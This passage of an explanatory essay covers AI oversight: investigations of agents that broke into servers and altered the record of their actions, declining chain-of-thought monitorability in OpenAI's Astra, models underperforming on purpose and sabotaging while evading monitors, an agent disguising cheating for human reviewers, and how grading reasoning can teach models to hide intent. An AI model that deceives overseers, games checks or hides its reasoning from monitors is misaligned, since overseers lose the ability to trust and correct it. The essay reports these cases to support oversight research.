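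The investigators also had no evidence from inside the network. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so their findings rest on messages, actions and chains of thought. A chain of thought is part of the policy's output, so a reason written there may accompany an action without causing it. With the model available, researchers could have changed the stated reason and checked whether the action changed, much as others edited the plan in the Sokoban network. The written reasons are still useful, because two agents may break into the same server for different reasons, one looking for answers and the other for information about the scorer. The investigation provides strong evidence of what the agents did, reasonable evidence of their stated motives as a group, and much less evidence about any single agent.

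### Why graders do not see the reasoning

Although the agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions, they made little effort to disguise their chains of thought. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned not to guard against a scorer reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often another language model, reads what the model produced and gives a score that contributes to the reward. OpenAI's policy is to exclude the chain of thought from this score. Suppose a grader deducts points whenever a model writes in its chain of thought that it is about to cheat. The model can avoid the deduction by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If the cheating itself goes unnoticed, the second option earns at least as much, so training may teach the model to hide its intention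 to cheat. METR gives the same reason for listing this policy among OpenAI's good safety practices.

OpenAI has not always followed the policy. It discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear damage, but couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the analysis.

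### A chain of thought that reveals less

*Monitorability* is the extent to which a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. It fell from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

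When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage. The testers found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, so OpenAI thinks the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

According to the overview, these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. But the decline doesn't seem to depend on such instructions. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, the longer safety document published with the model, as reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding Astra less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

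This complicates a more encouraging result from a simulation based on over 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, though we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

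The comparison between Sol and Astra also provides some of the most direct evidence that the first claim holds for highly capable agents, because the stronger model was harder to read. But the comparison measures how much a model's text reveals, not how hard its mechanisms are to understand. The two models may also differ in design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes Astra as a *looped transformer*, which runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Such a model can do more of its computation without writing anything down.

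Forkast blames this design for the less legible reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed were more concerned that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Researchers would then have to read the reasoning from the network's activity. They have done this with the Sokoban network, which also loops its layers but is far smaller.

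Reasoning can also become harder to interpret even when nothing is left out. OpenAI found that a model late in its reinforcement learning sometimes speculated at length about how it was being tested or scored. Researchers reading this text struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an evaluation.

### Evidence from inside the models

OpenAI says the results for Astra show a need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company's monitoring already includes classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they stop the run. Like the probes that predicted a web agent's invalid clicks, these classifiers can flag runs for a person to examine but don't show how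 the network produced the behaviour.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of an earlier METR report, mentions a case from one of Anthropic's system cards. An agent that had cheated on a task widened a confidence interval so that its answer would "look plausible", and its reasoning referred to human review. The change is visible in the agent's actions, but an honest analyst might make the same change for good reasons. Interpretability evidence is most useful for establishing the agent's purpose, and Anthropic used some to examine this case. One example chosen by the developer can't show how often such evidence would expose a fault that the transcript conceals.

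According to the same summary, about 25 of 44 incidents of misbehaviour involved deception, and five of these could have fooled users even on closer review. A careful reader could therefore have caught most of the known deception. But an incident had to be noticed to enter the collection, so the most successful deceptions are the least likely to be in it.

### Tracing a failure back to training

URIBurner attributes the cheating that METR observed to reinforcement learning that rewards results rather than honest effort. That would make it a reward error, and it is a plausible explanation. But at least three different histories could produce the same transcript of an agent cheating on an impossible task:

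- The training tasks contained loopholes, and cheating earned reward. The agent learned what the reward function taught it.
- The graders penalised cheating, but training ended before the agent had stopped doing it. More training on the same reward might remove the habit.
- The training tasks were all solvable and had no loopholes. The agent learned to keep trying new approaches until something worked, which was harmless until it met a task with no honest solution.

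The first is reward hacking, the second imperfect optimisation and the third misgeneralisation. To tell them apart, investigators would need the training reward, the training tasks and saved versions of the model. They could then score the cheating with the reward function, as an experimenter could for the two Breakout agents, and look for the point in training where it became common. Splitting the loss into the part caused by the reward and the part caused by imperfect optimisation is much harder, because nobody knows the best policy for tasks of this size.

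OpenAI has this information, but outsiders usually don't. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May. If the boards helped those agents earn reward, training could have reinforced their use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

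Developers can repair failures before they know the cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The new tests should catch the same failures if they return, but the attacks on the defended versions of KataGo showed that such tests also need variants that the model has not met in training.
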